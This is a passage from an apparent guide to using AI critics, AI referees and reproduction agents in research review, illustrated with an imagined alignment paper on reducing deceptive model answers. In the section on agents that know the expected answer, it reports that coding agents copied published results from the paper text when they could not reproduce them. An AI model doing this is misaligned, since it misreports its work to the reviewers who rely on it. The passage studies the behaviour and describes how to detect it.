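Suppose a comment has probability *p* of being correct and takes ten minutes to check. A false alarm wastes another 20 minutes, and catching a real bug saves an hour. The comment is then worth making if *p* is above 37.5%. If catching the flaw would save ten hours, as it might when other teams plan to build on a paper, the threshold falls to about 5%. A reviewer of important research should therefore accept more false objections than a programmer would, and the default settings of a commercial code reviewer may filter out too many comments.

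The companies have published little that measures precision directly. At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Some may have ignored correct comments, and others may have made harmless changes only because the tool suggested them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs and then try to verify them before anyone sees the results. Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. But according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic rolls out Code Review for Claude Code*, a company spokesperson said a finding counted as incorrect if an engineer closed the comment without fixing the problem, so a false comment that an engineer left open would not count.

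Even careful people find it hard to judge comments. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that experienced engineers struggled to assess comments on code they did not maintain. Several times she had thought a comment on her own old code was wrong, and only after an hour's work found that it was right.

Atlassian, a software company, has tested a tool that automatically checks AI comments on code. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes how it compares each comment with the code and looks for claims the code does not support. The tool could remove a comment about a function that doesn't exist, but it is also a language model and can make mistakes.

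The evidence on recall is better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments on 71.9% of the changes. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7% of all the bugs.

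Results were worse for large changes, for changes that mixed several kinds of file, and for bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. Recall fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where fewer of the bugs were visible in those lines. Some agents also relied on misleading descriptions of what the code did. These weaknesses all matter for alignment papers, where an error may come from a mismatch between the text, the evaluation script and the data.

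The benchmark has no precision figure, because it lists only one known bug per change and the best system made about six comments per review. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. They got this figure by combining two separate lists, which assumes that people would keep every correct comment from the agent and still find everything they had found alone.

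Those assumptions did not hold in an experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, in which 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted defects. The median developer found 50% of the defects with or without a review by GPT-4. Developers who had the AI review reported more issues, but the additional ones were mostly minor, and these developers tended to concentrate on the lines GPT-4 had flagged. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would give developers a better list to start from.

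To simulate a better tool, Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a review that identified every planted defect and told them an AI had written it. Those developers reported nearly all the defects but saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an industrial deployment, also found no conclusive evidence of saved time, and programmers took longer to complete their changes after the tool was introduced. So far, critics have a better record of helping people find flaws than of speeding up their reviews.

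### Using a critic on the imagined paper

In the imagined paper from earlier, a training method cuts deceptive answers from 80 to 20 out of 400. A reviewer who wants a critic model's help should give it the PDF, the appendices, the training and evaluation code, the instructions given to the AI judge, the training examples, and the 400 answers from before training and the 400 from after, with their labels. Without the answers, a critic could suggest that refusals were being counted as honest answers, but nobody could check.

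A request for criticism should make each objection easy to test. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) contains a useful example, a prompt for finding errors in mathematical solutions. It requires the critic to copy up to ten words exactly from the place where each error occurs and to explain the error in one sentence. The prompt also tells the critic that the solution is wrong and that listing several possible errors is better than missing the true one. Those instructions suit researchers who already know that the answer is wrong, but they would encourage the critic to invent flaws in a sound paper.

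A reviewer could adapt the prompt like this:

> List the flaws that could change the paper's main claim, with the most serious first. For each flaw, copy the passage or line of code word for word and give its location. Explain how the flaw would affect the result. Then describe a test that would show whether you are right, and run it if you can. If something is missing, quote the claim that depends on it. Check the paper's description of the code against the code itself. If you find no serious flaw, say so.

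The prompt asks the critic to quote a claim when something is missing because an absent control has no passage to quote. Some evidence also supports asking for a full list in order of importance. Yang and colleagues found that prompts encouraging a more thorough search improved detection by up to 5.8% for about 10% more cost, and that 89% of the known bugs an agent found were in its first three comments. Explicitly asking the critic to run tests is useful because the agents in their study mostly read code and seldom executed it.

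Suppose the critic returns four objections. The reviewer carries out the tests with these results:

| Objection | Quoted passage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as honest | "Label each answer deceptive or not deceptive" | Read the 60 answers whose label changed | 48 are refusals |
| The script cuts answers short | `max_words = 300` | Find the longest saved answer | 210 words |
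| Test prompts were used in training | "We train on the full prompt pool" | Find the passage, then compare the two sets of prompts | No such passage and no shared prompts |
| There is no comparison model | "Our method makes the model more honest" | List every model the team trained | Only one |

The reviewer keeps the objection about refusals, which is serious because the model answered the question without deception in only 12 of the 60 apparent improvements. The reviewer also keeps the objection about the missing comparison model.

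The other two objections are hallucinated flaws. The critic invented the quotation it gave for the supposed leak, which a reviewer can discover in seconds with a text search. The objection about short answers is more misleading because the quoted line is real and the script does limit answer length, but the limit changed nothing because no answer came near it. An exact quotation shows only that the critic is referring to something in the paper, and the reviewer still has to test whether it affects the result.

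Reviewers should also have evidence before they reject an objection. Trębacz's experience shows that a correct comment can look wrong to an expert for an hour. A reviewer who can neither confirm nor refute an objection can put it to the authors as a question.

The critic's list may also be incomplete. In this example, the critic did not mention that the judge might miss a new style of lie, so the reviewer should still read a sample of the answers the judge labelled honest. If the critic had objected that 400 short prompts are too weak a test, counting the saved answers could not have shown whether the objection was right.

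## Reading AI referee reports on a whole paper

An AI referee writes a complete report, so besides listing flaws as a critic model does, it has to work out what the paper contributes, compare it with earlier research and judge which problems matter most. AI referees have so far been better at finding specific errors than at making these wider judgements.

### How the AAAI-26 system writes a review

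The largest trial took place at AAAI-26. The organizers gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer.

Simply asking a model for a review tends to produce a poor one, so the team divided the work into eight stages. OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out all of them, and at each stage it had the paper and the results of the earlier stages:

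1. Story: identify the problem, the gap in earlier work that the paper claims to fill, and whether the evidence supports the main account.
2. Presentation: judge whether a researcher could follow the paper easily.
3. Evaluations: inspect the baselines, datasets, measurements and statistics, running Python code where useful.
4. Correctness: check equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with Python.
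5. Significance: search the web for closely related published work and compare the paper with it.
6. Draft: combine the findings into one review with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and references.
7. Self-critique: reread the draft against the paper and flag unsupported claims, factual mistakes and incomplete citations.
8. Final review: revise the draft to deal with the self-critique.

The system received only a PDF of each paper, so it could not check the code behind it. Its significance stage also had instructions to disregard preprints and other work that had not passed peer review. This rule would be a handicap in alignment research, where much work appears only as preprints or forum posts. The system could call a method new even if a forum post had described it two years earlier.

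A different model screened the finished reviews for offensive language, bias and clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. This model was not given the papers, so it could not catch false criticisms. The team also checked 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found no invented references and only one error, a wrong venue. A real reference may still not support the point the review makes with it.

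### What the AAAI survey measured

The survey asked authors and committee members how strongly they agreed with statements about a review, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest lead, 0.67 points, was for accurately identifying technical errors. However, they thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues (a difference of 0.38 points), to make technical errors of their own (0.22) and to include wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

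Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The survey doesn't show whether they had good reasons to change their minds. The low figure doesn't mean the reviews were useless, since some reviewers may already have found the same problems.

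People chose whether to respond, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to. The 2,009 questionnaires about AI reviews cover at most 9% of the reviews the system wrote. Authors completed 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge reviews more harshly than committee members do, the AI reviews would score higher in the combined figures even if they were no better.

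The team also compared the two groups and found that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Their stronger preference may have had little to do with accuracy, because the AI reviews never recommended rejection, and Goldberg and colleagues had found that authors give lower ratings to reviews that do. Respondents in both groups, however careful, could also report only their impressions of the reviews.

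### How scientists rated individual criticisms

Kim and colleagues collected better evidence by having scientists judge each criticism separately. The three AI reviewers could open the manuscript, its supplementary files and any code, and make up to five criticisms per paper. For each criticism, a scientist in the field decided whether it was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst of each paper's human reviewers.

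| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct criticisms were significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 clearly outscored the best human, while the other two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the human's.

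These percentages don't measure how many problems each reviewer found. Human reviewers wrote about twice as many criticisms as the AI reviewers, which were limited to five. The top-rated humans made 544 criticisms that met all three conditions and GPT-5.2 made 259, counting a criticism twice if two scientists rated it. Adding a list of typos also lowers a human reviewer's percentage without making the review worse.

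The limit may also explain why this study and the AAAI survey seem to disagree about minor issues. An AI referee that can make only five points has to choose the important ones, whereas the AAAI system wrote long reviews. But a limit of five may be too strict. In a later test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made 27% of the best human criticisms when limited to five points and 42% when allowed 15. Its precision stayed at about 95%, although an AI system did the scoring.

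Of the issues the AI reviewers raised, 26% were not raised by any of the paper's human reviewers. About 82% of these were correct, compared with 84% of the issues that a human also raised, and a somewhat smaller share were highly significant. A reviewer therefore has little reason to dismiss an AI's objection just because no human raised it.

The scientists also left 260 comments about specific weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that they didn't know what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis, but the scientist who rated the criticism explained that CERN, the laboratory involved, keeps this information internal. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

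In 37 cases, the AI reviewer criticized a paper for omitting something it included. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air quality did not correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction over eight lines and gave its equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the volume of material. When an agent has read more than it can hold at once, it summarizes the material and may lose details.

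Users of a public AI referee had similar complaints. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that offers reviews by OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab rather than from OpenAI. Visitors downvoted 283 comments, and an AI model sorted these by the likely reason. About 39% raised a problem that did not exist, 17% were trivial and 15% demanded unreasonable detail. Another 22% were correct but the user had dismissed them. Only 2.5% of all comments received a vote, so these figures do not give an error rate.

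The scientists in Kim's study praised the AI reviewers most often for their scrutiny of statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the submitted code (28). One said they did not regularly inspect code themselves because it would take too long. Both strengths would help in reviewing an experimental alignment paper, provided the team releases its code.

### How many planted errors AI referees find

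The AAAI team used GPT-5.4 to insert 783 errors into copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The eight-stage system caught 64% of the errors, and a single prompt caught 43%. The system did best on correctness errors (76%) and worst on significance errors (45%). The significance stage alone had caught 53% of the significance errors, so the final review left out some of its findings. If a tool saves its intermediate notes, they are worth reading.

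Other researchers have run similar tests. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, 2025) built a GPT-5 checker that looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. Nguyen and colleagues' test covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) compared twelve systems on 30 recent papers, with errors ranging from subtle to blatant. The table also includes Litvak's test on psychology papers.

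| Study | Papers with planted errors | Best recall | False alarms counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 5 in AI | 60% | Yes, by people |
| *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* | 120 in AI | 64% | No |
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 71% | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 in eight fields | 72% | No |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 71% | Yes, by AI and software |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 81% | Yes, by AI and software |

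The studies planted different errors, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The best results are well above the quarter to a third of errors that unaided human reviewers usually find in comparable experiments, but nobody tested human reviewers on these papers.

Results also depend heavily on the model and the instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models a one-sentence request to write a journal referee's report on each astrophysics paper. GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. With 978 lines of instructions, Claude's recall rose from 37% to 53% on these papers and from 44% to 72% on the machine-learning papers. With the longer instructions, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations in the astrophysics papers. It ran none when given the one-sentence request, although it had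 the same tools.

Every system in Litvak's study missed the same seven of the 100 errors, all of them omissions. From one paper he had removed the details of its pre-registration (a study plan publicly fixed before data collection) and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without that statement, they might have tried many analyses and reported only those that worked, but no system mentioned this possibility. Litvak compares this with AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even when given the original.

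By contrast, the best system in the study by Nguyen and colleagues found 85% of the planted flaws in experimental design and analysis, such as misinterpreted results, but only 47% of small changes to equations. The design and analysis flaws were in sentences that the system could read and compare with the rest of the paper.

This difference matters for alignment papers because several of the flaws in the imagined paper about deceptive answers are omissions. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments from their test because such flaws are hard to score. A recall of 81% on machine-learning papers is therefore weak evidence that an AI referee would notice a missing comparison model.

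### How often the criticisms are wrong

Bianchi and colleagues personally checked 316 mistakes their tool reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. In Kim's study, scientists rated 14% to 18% of each AI reviewer's criticisms as incorrect or unclear. The two studies used different papers and standards, but in both, people rejected about one AI criticism in six.

Zubeldia and colleagues ran the AI referees on unaltered papers and report lower false-alarm rates, below 10% for most systems. But these rates cover only the objections that an AI model had picked out as clear-cut. Other models and automated checks judged those objections without human review, and ambiguous results did not count as false.

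Mathematical objections were the least reliable in that study. The automated checks rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. This is hard to reconcile with the results from Bianchi's team, whose tool reported mathematical mistakes more often than any other kind (54% of all the mistakes it reported across 2,500 papers). If two-thirds of those mathematical reports were false, the tool's overall precision would be at most 64%.

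Bianchi's tool uses a second model to remove doubtful objections, which may account for some of the gap. Zubeldia and colleagues judged the mathematics with software from Skepthical, an AI referee that they had built and were testing in the same study, and that software may also have made mistakes. Until someone settles the question, reviewers should work through each mathematical objection before accepting or rejecting it.

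### Whether a second AI referee helps

Different models miss different errors. In Litvak's study, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best single system caught 71. Nguyen and colleagues raised recall from 72% to 83% by combining six models. Litvak found no additional errors by running the same model three times, so a reviewer who wants a second AI opinion should get it from a different model.

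Finding the extra errors took many more comments. In Litvak's results, the eleven systems together made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates, while the best system alone made 512. A few systems would have given most of the benefit, but neither study counted the false alarms in the combined lists.

A second AI referee also adds less variety than a second human would. Kim and colleagues checked every pair of criticisms from two reviewers of the same paper to see whether both made the same point about the same part of it. About 21% of the pairs matched when both reviewers were AI systems, compared with about 3% when both were human.

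Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and the human reviews about nine. Two reviewers who agree completely match on 4 of 16 pairs of criticisms (25%) if they each make four, but on only 9 of 81 pairs (11%) if they each make nine. Even allowing for this, the AI reviewers agreed with each other more than the human reviewers did.

Adding one AI referee to a human panel is more promising. A single AI reviewer also raised 27% of the criticisms in a given human's review, and another human raised 26%. AI and human reviewers also tend to notice different things. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and other aspects of the paper as a whole.

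*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that conferences should not use today's AI systems to write reviews. It compared human and AI reviews of ICLR 2026 papers and found that AI reviewers agreed too much, both on the same paper and across different ones. If AI reviewers all miss the same flaw, every author whose paper has it benefits.

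### Bias towards AI-written papers

Many authors now use AI to write, so a preference for AI-written text would distort reviews. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this preference in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text an AI had written, and classified a text as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%.

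In the ICLR data, scores from AI-assisted reviews were higher than those from unassisted reviews by 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.25 points for other papers. This apparent preference for AI-assisted papers disappeared when Sharma and colleagues controlled for quality. AI-assisted papers tended to be weaker, and AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, whether or not those papers were AI-assisted.

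As an invented example, suppose AI-assisted reviews add 0.8 points to every weak paper and 0.1 to every strong one. If 75% of AI-assisted papers and 20% of other papers are weak, the AI-assisted papers gain about 0.63 points on average and the others gain 0.24. AI-assisted papers therefore gain almost 0.4 points more, although no reviewer has favoured AI writing.

The leniency is still a problem, because a review should stop weak papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarizes an earlier analysis of ICLR reviews, which also found that AI-assisted reviews gave the same papers slightly higher scores, by about 0.14 points. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, reviews written entirely by AI gave scores in such a narrow range that they did not separate good papers from bad ones. These reviews were also much more lenient than those by people who used AI help.

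AI systems reviewing without a person may also prefer AI writing. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave AI-written papers an average score of 6.21 and accepted 78% of them, compared with 5.94 and 49% for human-written papers. These figures alone don't show whether the AI-written papers were better or the reviewers just preferred AI writing.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* avoids this difficulty by comparing each paper with a rewritten copy of itself. AI models rewrote 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 without doing any new research. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, the rewrites raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Some rewrites changed more than the style, but mostly by adding invented material, such as interpretations that the experiments did not support. The rewritten papers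 were also more alike than the originals.

The position paper calls this practice paper laundering. Paper laundering is a good reason to ignore an AI referee's overall score, particularly for alignment papers that AI agents wrote. But the experiment measured scores, so it does not show whether a rewrite also makes an AI referee less likely to find a specific error.

### Checking the report

A reviewer should start with the comments that would change the verdict if true, and check the quickest of those first. Claims that something is missing often meet both conditions. Suppose an AI referee objects that a team never tested its AI judge. The reviewer might search the appendices and find that two people labelled 100 of the answers by hand. The objection would then be false, but the reviewer could still ask how often those people disagreed with the judge.

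The reviewer should check mathematical objections next, because they can be fatal to a paper and there is conflicting evidence about how reliable they are. The reviewer can redo the disputed step, try it with simple numbers or ask the AI referee for a short script that does the calculation.

When an AI referee asks for more experiments, the reviewer needs to decide whether the results could change the main claim. The referee might ask the imagined team to repeat its work on five larger models, including some that outsiders cannot train, which could be unreasonable. A request for a comparison model with ordinary training would be more reasonable, because the main claim depends on that comparison and it would take only one more training run.

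The reviewer should also check the report's praise. If the report describes the method as new, for example, the reviewer should find out whether the AI's search included preprints and alignment forums.

Omissions are harder, because there is no comment to check. Before opening the AI report, the reviewer can write down what a paper of this kind ought to disclose. Doing this first also guards against the tendency that Tufano and colleagues saw in programmers, who concentrated on the lines an AI had flagged. For the imagined paper, the list might include:

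- whether the team tested more than the 400 prompts it reports, and why it dropped any
- how many times it trained the model, and whether the reported run was typical or the best
- whether it chose its measure of deception before seeing the results
- how many answers were refusals before and after training
- which other abilities it tested, and whether any got worse

If the team had written 600 prompts and left out 200 on which the method failed, the fall from 80 deceptive answers to 20 would be accurate but misleading, and nothing in the text would look wrong. The reviewer can give the AI referee the list of questions and ask it to quote the sentence that answers each one. This should be easier for a model than noticing unprompted that something is missing. If it finds no answer to a question, the reviewer can search the paper and then ask the authors.

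## Rerunning the experiments automatically

An AI agent that can open files and run commands can try to check whether a paper's code produces the reported numbers, which an AI referee that reads only the text cannot do. How much a matching number proves depends on how much of the original experiment the agent reused.

### Levels of checking

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) describe four ways to check a result. A checker can run the original code on the original data, write new code from the paper's description and run it on the same data, try other reasonable analyses of that data, or collect new data. They call the first three "reproduction", using the word more broadly than for rerunning the original code alone.

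In alignment research the data are often a model's answers, which anyone with access to the model can generate again. A reviewer of the imagined paper, in which deceptive answers fell from 20% to 5% of 400 prompts, could therefore make these checks:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the released code | The code does not produce the reported 5%, or works only on the authors' computer | Anything wrong in the code or the design, such as counting refusals as honest |
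| Rebuild missing code from the paper | The paper leaves out a decisive step, or the original script has a bug | A flaw in the method as the paper describes it, such as a judge with only two labels |
| Repeat with new prompts, models or random seeds | The result was luck, or holds only for these prompts or this model | A flaw that every repeat shares, such as the same faulty judge |

(A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. With the same seed, a program should make the same choices again.)

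Rerunning an experiment faithfully also repeats any flaws in its design or code. Brodeur and colleagues deliberately included papers with known coding errors in their trial, and the organizers could still reproduce the selected results after small adjustments such as changing file paths. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a paper whose code gave people recorded as white or "other" the same value in a variable for colour. Rerunning the original code would have repeated this error, but fixing it significantly changed the main findings.

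Rebuilding the code could expose such an error, because a second programmer is unlikely to make the same slip. But a mismatch is then harder to interpret. One paper that Kohler and colleagues used did not explain how its data recorded party membership. One agent guessed that 100 meant Democrats, while another correctly guessed 200. If an agent rebuilt the imagined paper's evaluation and got 11%, the original script might have a bug, the agent might have made a mistake, or the paper might have omitted part of the judge's instructions.

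A failed replication on a different model may just mean that the method works on fewer models than the paper suggests, possibly only the one the team trained.

### How an agent reruns a paper

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PaperRepro*, describe a system that divides the work among four agents:

1. Build the environment. A setup agent reads the instructions and code, installs the necessary software and plans the order in which to run the scripts.
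2. Run. An execution agent follows the plan and saves the results and logs as files. If a script only displays a figure on the screen, the agent adds a command to save it.
3. Repair. When a script fails, the execution agent reads the log, makes a small change to a copy of the script and tries again. It keeps a record of its changes.
4. Compare. A scoring agent finds each reported table or figure in the paper and checks it against the new one, allowing for differences in rounding and layout.
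5. Report. A fourth agent writes up the results, the main steps and any failures.

In a test on 30 papers, accuracy was 43.3% when separate agents ran the code and scored the result, and 30.0% when a single agent did both.

When an agent fails to reproduce a paper, the agent itself is often at fault. In 32 cases, the system judged a paper's main findings irreproducible although the answer key, based on experts' reports, rated them reproducible. Fourteen of these failures came from setting up the software, and seven from choosing the wrong script or running scripts in the wrong order. In six more, the code ran but the system did not save the right outputs or could not match them to the paper. Two may have been mistakes in the answer key. A reviewer should therefore read the log before telling authors that their results do not reproduce.

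The reviewer also needs to check the agent's repairs, because some of them change the experiment. Examples are deleting a prompt that crashes the script, raising the limit on answer length and substituting a newer model. The reviewer can let the agent freely make repairs that leave the experiment unchanged, such as correcting a file path or installing a missing package, and require it to stop and ask before making any others.

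Such a system is attractive because it costs little to run. PaperRepro's model usage cost an average of $1.93 per paper, while Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 for reproducing one study at ten leading economics journals. In a single comparison, on one figure from a *Nature* paper, PaperRepro took about 15 minutes and a human expert about an hour, but this excludes the time a person would need to check the agent's work.

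### Progress since 2025

Early results were poor. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, including writing the code and running the experiments. The papers' authors helped divide the task into 8,316 parts that could be graded separately. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and on a subset of the papers no model outperformed people with machine-learning PhDs.

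Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, tested an easier task. They removed functions, which are self-contained pieces of a program, from the code of four machine-learning papers. Agents had to write the missing functions and get results within 5% of the originals. The best agent succeeded 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. The agents' first attempts usually crashed. Debugging got the code running again in 29.1% of runs, but only 18.6% ended with correct code.

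Hu and colleagues instead asked agents to judge 112 social science papers on a scale from 1 (the main findings are irreproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible). The best existing agent gave the right score for 21.4% of the papers, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Hu and colleagues then built an agent that reached 36.6%, and PaperRepro later reached 44.6%.

These scores are less impressive than they look. A program that gave every paper a 4 without running anything would have been right 42.9% of the time, because 4 was the correct score for 48 of the papers. PaperRepro correctly identified only 14% of the papers that should have scored 2, meaning their code had minor errors or inconsistencies that did not overturn the main findings. But PaperRepro used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

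Agents soon became too good for another benchmark, CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can run the code behind papers in computer science, social science and medicine. Much of the gain came from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 42% for that model with an older scaffold, and the page *Claude Code* lists 78% for the same model with Anthropic's coding agent, at about half the cost. After correcting some grading errors, the benchmark's developers announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that it was no longer a useful test of agents' accuracy. Nadgir, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, argue that researchers should keep using such benchmarks to study other questions, such as how reliable agents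 are, whether they take shortcuts and how much they help people.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 221 results from 54 papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reproduced 93.4% of the results, and every tested result for 78.0% of the papers. It fixed broken file paths and missing packages without human help. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex reproduced 62.1% of the results, and every tested result for 35.8% of the papers.

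Alizadeh and colleagues tested the agents only on results known to be reproducible, apart from ten with missing data or code. They left out any result that differed between three manual runs of the original code. This rule would exclude many alignment experiments, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Agents have also become much better at writing missing code. Kohler and colleagues gave them the data and a description of the methods for 48 social science papers, but no original code or results. The best agent, GPT-5.4 with a scaffold called OpenCode, got the direction of the effect right in 91% of the estimates it produced. Always guessing "positive" would have been right for 68%. More than 80% of its estimates were also within 1.96 standard errors of the original, a common test of statistical compatibility. But it did not produce 14% of the estimates.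 Even the highest-scoring agents earned the top grade, given for numbers within about 2% of the originals, on only about a fifth of the papers.

An agent may also get a different answer when it repeats the same task. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the process with two agents on 20 papers, between 25% and 32% of the paired estimates differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. A reviewer who asks an agent to rebuild an experiment should have it do so more than once and look for the choices that made the results differ.

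Most of this progress has been in social science, where the code usually analyses a fixed dataset. The imagined paper's evaluation script is similar if the team saved the model's answers. Retraining the model is closer to the task in PaperBench, whose 2025 scores are too old to show what a current agent could do.

### Agents that know the expected answer

An agent that can see the reported result may copy it instead of reproducing it. The study by Alizadeh and colleagues included ten results that could not be reproduced, and the correct response was to report that they couldn't be. Claude Code and Codex did this every time when they had only the code and data. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these ten results fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%. The agents tended to take the expected numbers from the text.

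The wording of the request also mattered. In another test, Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents the paper and told them to explore alternative analyses and choose the results closest to the published ones. Accuracy on the ten impossible tasks was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex, but accuracy on the whole set held steady or rose, so the overall score alone would not have revealed the problem.

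Kohler and colleagues saw the same behaviour in early versions of their system, where agents that could see the results often copied them. The researchers then hid the numbers and gave the agents blank tables to fill in. They also searched the logs for forbidden files and checked whether the code calculated each result or had it hard-coded.

A reviewer can do the same on a small scale. For the imagined paper, the reviewer should give the agent the code, the prompts and the trained model, but not the PDF or any other file that contains the 5%. The reviewer should ask the agent to report the rate the code produces, not to confirm that the method works. The reviewer can then compare that rate with the 5% and trace it back to the saved answers.

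### A randomized trial of people with and without AI

Benchmarks measure what agents can do alone. The trial by Brodeur and colleagues tested whether AI helped people who were checking research. It ran at seven one-day events between February and November 2024, with 288 researchers in 103 teams. The organizers randomly formed teams within groups that preferred the same software, then randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions:

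- 33 human-only teams, which could not use AI
- 35 AI-assisted teams, which could use ChatGPT however they liked
- 35 AI-led teams, which were supposed to work through ChatGPT without reading the paper, code or data themselves

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each team received one of 12 published social science studies with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors and suggest up to two robustness checks, which are further analyses that test whether a result depends on a particular choice.

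| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams with two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors (those that could in theory affect the claims being tested) as AI-assisted teams. This was the only statistically significant difference between the two groups in the table, so AI assistance did not make the teams measurably faster or more accurate. But in focus groups held the following year, AI-assisted participants said that AI had sped up their work.

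There are some reasons for caution about the result on major errors. The number of errors found varied widely between teams, and the human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found the most. Brodeur and colleagues saw no significant difference between human-only and AI-assisted teams in the share of already known errors they found. Teams also found it much easier to reproduce a result than to find what was wrong with it. Across all three conditions, the average team found only about 15% of the known errors, even with the code and most of a day to examine it.

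The participants also received co-authorship regardless of their results, so they may have tried less hard than reviewers who intended to rely on the paper. The organizers trusted AI-led teams not to look at the files. The trial covered only a small, non-random selection of studies.

Later agents have made the 37% figure obsolete as an estimate of what AI can do with little human help. ChatGPT's programming tool ran Python, while the teams' studies used R or Stata, and AI-led teams sometimes had to run its code on their own computers. Claude Code can now install what it needs, run the scripts and fix them. Its 78.0% figure in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues comes from different papers and a different test, so the difference between the two figures is not an exact measure of progress.

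Human-only teams already reproduced 94% of the results, so better agents would help expert teams more by saving time and money than by raising their success rate. It is still uncertain whether today's agents would help those teams find more major errors, because Alizadeh and colleagues did not test error detection. An agent that gets the code running in minutes could give a reviewer more time to read it, but it could also make reading the code seem unnecessary.

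### Deciding whether two results match

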